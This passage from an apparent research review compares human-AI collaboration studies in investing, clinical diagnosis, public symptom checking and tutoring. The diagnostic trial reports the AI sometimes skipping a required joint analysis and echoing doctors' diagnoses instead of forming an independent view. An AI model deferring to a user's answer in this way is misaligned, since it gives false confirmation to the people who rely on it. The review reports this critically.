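| Satisfied after seeing the result | 67% | 43% |

Reicherts and colleagues' conclusion that ExtendAI led to slightly better outcomes is too strong. They ran no significance tests, and the difference of 0.7 in the number of countries added could easily be chance, given 21 participants and a standard deviation of four to six. ExtendAI's users also spread their money more evenly across countries, but RecommendAI's users did slightly better at spreading it across industries.

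The last two rows show that people felt surer with a recommendation but were less happy once they saw how it had turned out. A follow-up, *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), reports that people tended to blame RecommendAI for disappointing results, whereas with ExtendAI they seemed to feel that the decisions were their own. That sense of ownership might matter a lot to someone who has to live with a decision for years, but it doesn't make the decision better. The results here also depended on prices that nobody could have predicted.

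Participants using ExtendAI spent about eight minutes just writing down their plans. Some of the benefit may have come from this writing, which people could do without AI. A comparison group that wrote plans but got no comments would have shown how much. Participants split evenly on which assistant they preferred overall.

### Doctors and a language model comparing diagnoses

A larger trial tested something closer to joint reasoning. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 American doctors had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases based on real patients. The assistant was GPT-4 with a long prompt and no further training.

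In one group, doctors saw the AI's analysis before answering. In the other, they first answered using the usual reference sources, then pasted the case and their answer into the chat. The AI then listed where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, criticised each diagnosis and invited discussion. Two doctors who did not know the source of each answer graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

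| | Average score | Gain over doctors without AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% | – |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

(The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which seems to be the median.)

Both groups clearly did better than doctors without AI. Neither did better than the AI alone, although the difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore doesn't support the result that Fortune described, in which doctors who gave a second opinion on ChatGPT's diagnosis did better than either doctors or the AI alone. Whether the doctor or the AI went first made no detectable difference to the overall score, but doctors did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, when the AI went first.

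The score for doctors without AI comes from the first answers of the group that later consulted the AI. Those doctors then looked at each case again, which might have improved some answers even without the AI. After they consulted the AI, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative prompt. An earlier trial by some of the same researchers, with the same cases and scoring, found no significant benefit from ordinary GPT-4, even though the model alone did about as well as in the new trial. Comparing the two trials comes close to a test of transfer, though with a prompt in place of training. But the trials also differed in other ways. In the earlier one, 32% of the doctors had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one, where a facilitator also showed everyone how to paste in the full case.

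It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from reasoning together. When the doctor went first, a third of the participants discussed nothing with the AI beyond the required input, yet all of them changed at least one answer after reading its analysis.

The transcripts show two problems that training might fix. First, the AI left out the joint analysis in 10% of cases where the doctor went first, although its prompt required one. Jain hopes training would remove this unreliability.

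Second, the AI's opinion was often not independent of the doctor's. The AI was instructed to set the doctor's answer aside while forming its own, but in 48% of a sample of cases where the doctor went first, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses. This happened in only 3% of cases where the AI went first and could not have seen them. Because the AI is partly repeating the doctor's view, a doctor who takes such agreement as confirmation is making the error that Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect.

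*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) finds the same influence and finds that it can help or harm. The paper's prompt has the AI offer to read the doctor's assessment before starting its own analysis, which seems to make this influence more likely. A developer could avoid this by having the interface withhold the doctor's diagnosis until the AI has recorded its own.

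Other trials with doctors fit this pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier trial on managing patients' care, in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer, and did not automatically beat GPT-4 alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in health care, in which AI generally helped clinicians, but clinician and AI together beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI finished and handed over to the other.

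### Members of the public describing symptoms

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested 1,298 people in the UK who, unlike doctors, mostly can't tell which details matter or judge a diagnosis. Participants read descriptions of medical problems and were asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each consulted one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) that had not been specially trained or prompted to collaborate. A fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search.

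When the researchers gave the models the written scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the fourth group at choosing what to do, and significantly worse at naming a relevant condition.

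The transcripts show where the models' knowledge got lost.

| | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model in conversation with a person | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| The person's final answer | under 34.5% |

The first loss came largely from missing information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's opening message left out important details, and more details came out later in only seven of these. The second loss came from people not recognising the right answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions people finally listed, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

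Clarifying questions could reduce the first loss but not the second. At best, about half of the relevant suggestions reached people's final answers. If perfect questioning raised the middle row to 95% and people still adopted half of the relevant suggestions, they would name a relevant condition less than half the time. To do much better, the assistant would also have to help people choose between the possibilities by giving reliable statements of confidence or an explanation they could check against the symptoms.

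The models also made mistakes that an explanation might not reveal. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. A model correctly told one to get emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with language models simulating the participants. The simulated participants did better than the real ones, and their scores on each scenario were only weakly related to people's. This is strong evidence against using simulated users to show that an assistant is ready for the public, at least when the simulation relies on prompting alone.

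The study is a limited guide to current assistants because its models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants also read about an illness instead of having one, and a person in pain might try harder or notice details that a written scenario leaves out. Even so, the study shows that a model capable of answering correctly can still fail to help the person asking.

### A trained tutor in the classroom

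*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a classroom trial by Google's LearnLM team and the learning company Eedi, is the only study in this section that used a model its developer had trained for the role it played. The model, LearnLM, also had a prompt instructing it to use questions to lead pupils to their own mistakes, and notes on the misconception behind each wrong answer.

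The 165 pupils, aged 13 to 15, attended five schools in the UK. When a pupil got a maths question wrong, the platform offered either a prewritten hint or an online chat with a tutor. It randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or LearnLM. A human tutor checked every message that LearnLM drafted, and approved 76% of them with at most a trivial change.

| | Hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
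|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Eventually overcame the misconception | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Right on the first question of the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the most informative because pupils answered that question without help. Supervised LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 points, but the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4. The team estimates a 93.6% probability that it was really better. Its advantage over hints is much more certain.

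This is good evidence that a trained model can be useful to real pupils, on an outcome that matters in school. But the trial didn't isolate the effect of the training, because the same model without that training might have done equally well with the same prompt, notes and supervision. The pupils also solved problems with known answers, and the trial followed them only to the next topic.

The supervisors' edits show how real pupils respond to friction. The most common reason for changing a draft (44% of edits) was that LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience. One tutor described a typical pupil's response as "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Without supervision, some pupils might have left.

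The trial's results also differ from the simulated results on tutoring, in which LearnLM 2.0 Flash hardly raised the solve rate of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' simulated pupil. The two results don't directly conflict, because the classroom version had human supervision and notes on the pupil's mistake, and may have been a different model. But a developer who relied only on the simulation might have abandoned a useful tutor.

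Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford put the trial in context in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review of research on AI in education. Of 1,686 papers, they identified 52 with strong causal evidence, meaning the study design could separate the AI's effect from other influences. In *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, an Education Week article on the review, Schwartz (2026) notes that some uses looked more promising than others but almost all came with caveats.

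The review found that students tended to learn more when they used AI to understand material than when they had it produce work for them, although neither use helped consistently. In one experiment, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic with or without AI. Those with AI knew more about the topic, even a week later, and the gains lasted better among students who used it for explanations than among those who used it to draft essays. However, the students chose how to use AI, so existing differences between them may partly explain why the gains lasted better in one group.

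Several results suggest that assistants that make people think are not always better. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues with 199 American college students, those who got the answer and an explanation immediately did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints, although the hints made students feel more independent. By contrast, in an earlier study of Turkish high-school students, a tutor that gave hints worked better than an ordinary chatbot. Walker and colleagues suggest that the content of the help may explain the difference, because the Turkish tutor used guidance written by teachers and never gave the answer. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' reward, which penalises a tutor for giving away the answer, would have favoured the hints in both studies.

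Rules built into the interface sometimes mattered more than the AI. An AI tutor on a maths platform for American middle schools produced a significant gain on practised material only when pupils had to answer three questions correctly in a row before moving on. An experiment with 241 German pupils found no benefit from adding motivational or strategy prompts to a chatbot.

As in the studies of conversation, enjoyment was a poor guide. The review lists several tools that students liked better than the alternative but learned no more from, and it finds no evidence yet of long-term gains. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies by one researcher. In the first, a little practice with an AI tutor may have helped struggling middle-school pupils with maths, while in the second, an AI assistant made college students less engaged and lowered their grades.

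### If the AI decides better alone

Emanuel and colleagues' argument that AI alone will give better care than doctors working with AI has since grown stronger. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

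The comparison somewhat overstates the system's advantage. Park (2026), in a Korean report for iNews24, relays TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams would normally handle such hard cases, and the study did not include them. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the cases were also simulations, which don't measure how patients fare. But the gap was 47 points, so the system could still lead after large corrections for these problems. Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian report for InternetUA, attributes much of the improvement to better underlying models, so it will probably continue.

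A short calculation shows why this matters for joint reasoning. Suppose an AI is right with probability *a*. A person who reviews its answers corrects a share *c* of its mistakes and wrongly overturns a share *m* of its right answers. The person improves the result only if

*c*(1 − *a*) > *m* × *a*

The table assumes a capable reviewer who corrects half of the AI's mistakes.

| AI's accuracy alone | Gain from the corrections | Right answers the person can overturn before the team does worse than the AI |
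|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 points | 50% |
| 83% | 8.5 points | 10% |
| 95% | 2.5 points | 2.6% |

As the AI improves, even a good reviewer has less to add and must be more careful not to interfere. This is consistent with the 2024 meta-analysis, in which teams did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person. An assistant that invited the person to contest every conclusion might make the team do even worse.

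One reply is that *a* also depends on the person. In most tests of AI alone, somebody has already written up the case. MAI-DxO had to ask for its information, but from a simulated patient. In Bean and colleagues' study, the models' chance of naming a relevant condition fell from about 95% to about 69% when ordinary people supplied the facts. An AI that needs a person to supply local knowledge isn't deciding alone. This reply weakens as AI systems gain direct access to records, cameras and sensors, though much of what Dr. Di knows about Ty is unlikely to be in any record.

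The reply from values is stronger. The choice of treatment, unlike a diagnosis, often has no right answer. Even an AI that can predict the results of an operation more accurately than any surgeon has to find out whether the patient would accept months of recovery for a small chance of walking without pain. The patient may not know until they have talked it through. This is a reason for the AI to talk through the decision with the patient, but not for a doctor to join the conversation.

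One reason to keep doctors involved is oversight. *Beyond autonomy* argues for AI "teammates" that preserve clinical judgement, noting that an earlier Google system beat primary-care doctors on 30 of 32 measures, but in text-only tests with unlimited time, no real patients and no responsibility for the outcome. In Everett and colleagues' trial, one doctor noticed that the AI had described a patient as feverish at 99.6 °F, which is below the usual threshold. Somebody also has to answer for mistakes. According to a summary of Emanuel and colleagues' essay by epocrates, a medical reference service, regulation and liability assume a supervising human, and there is no payment category for care without a clinician. Governments and insurers can change these rules, and the rules aren't evidence that a supervisor makes care better.

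A person can also oversee an AI without going through every case with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI gets 83 of 100 cases right, and a doctor who reviews its answers corrects half of its mistakes but overturns a tenth of its right answers. Reviewing all 100 cases corrects 8.5 mistakes on average but introduces 8.3 new ones, a net gain of only 0.2. Now suppose the doctor reviews only the 30 cases where the AI's confidence is lowest, and these contain 12 of its 17 mistakes. The review then corrects 6 mistakes and introduces 1.8, a net gain of about 4 cases in 100. The doctor helps far more by reviewing fewer cases, provided that the AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.
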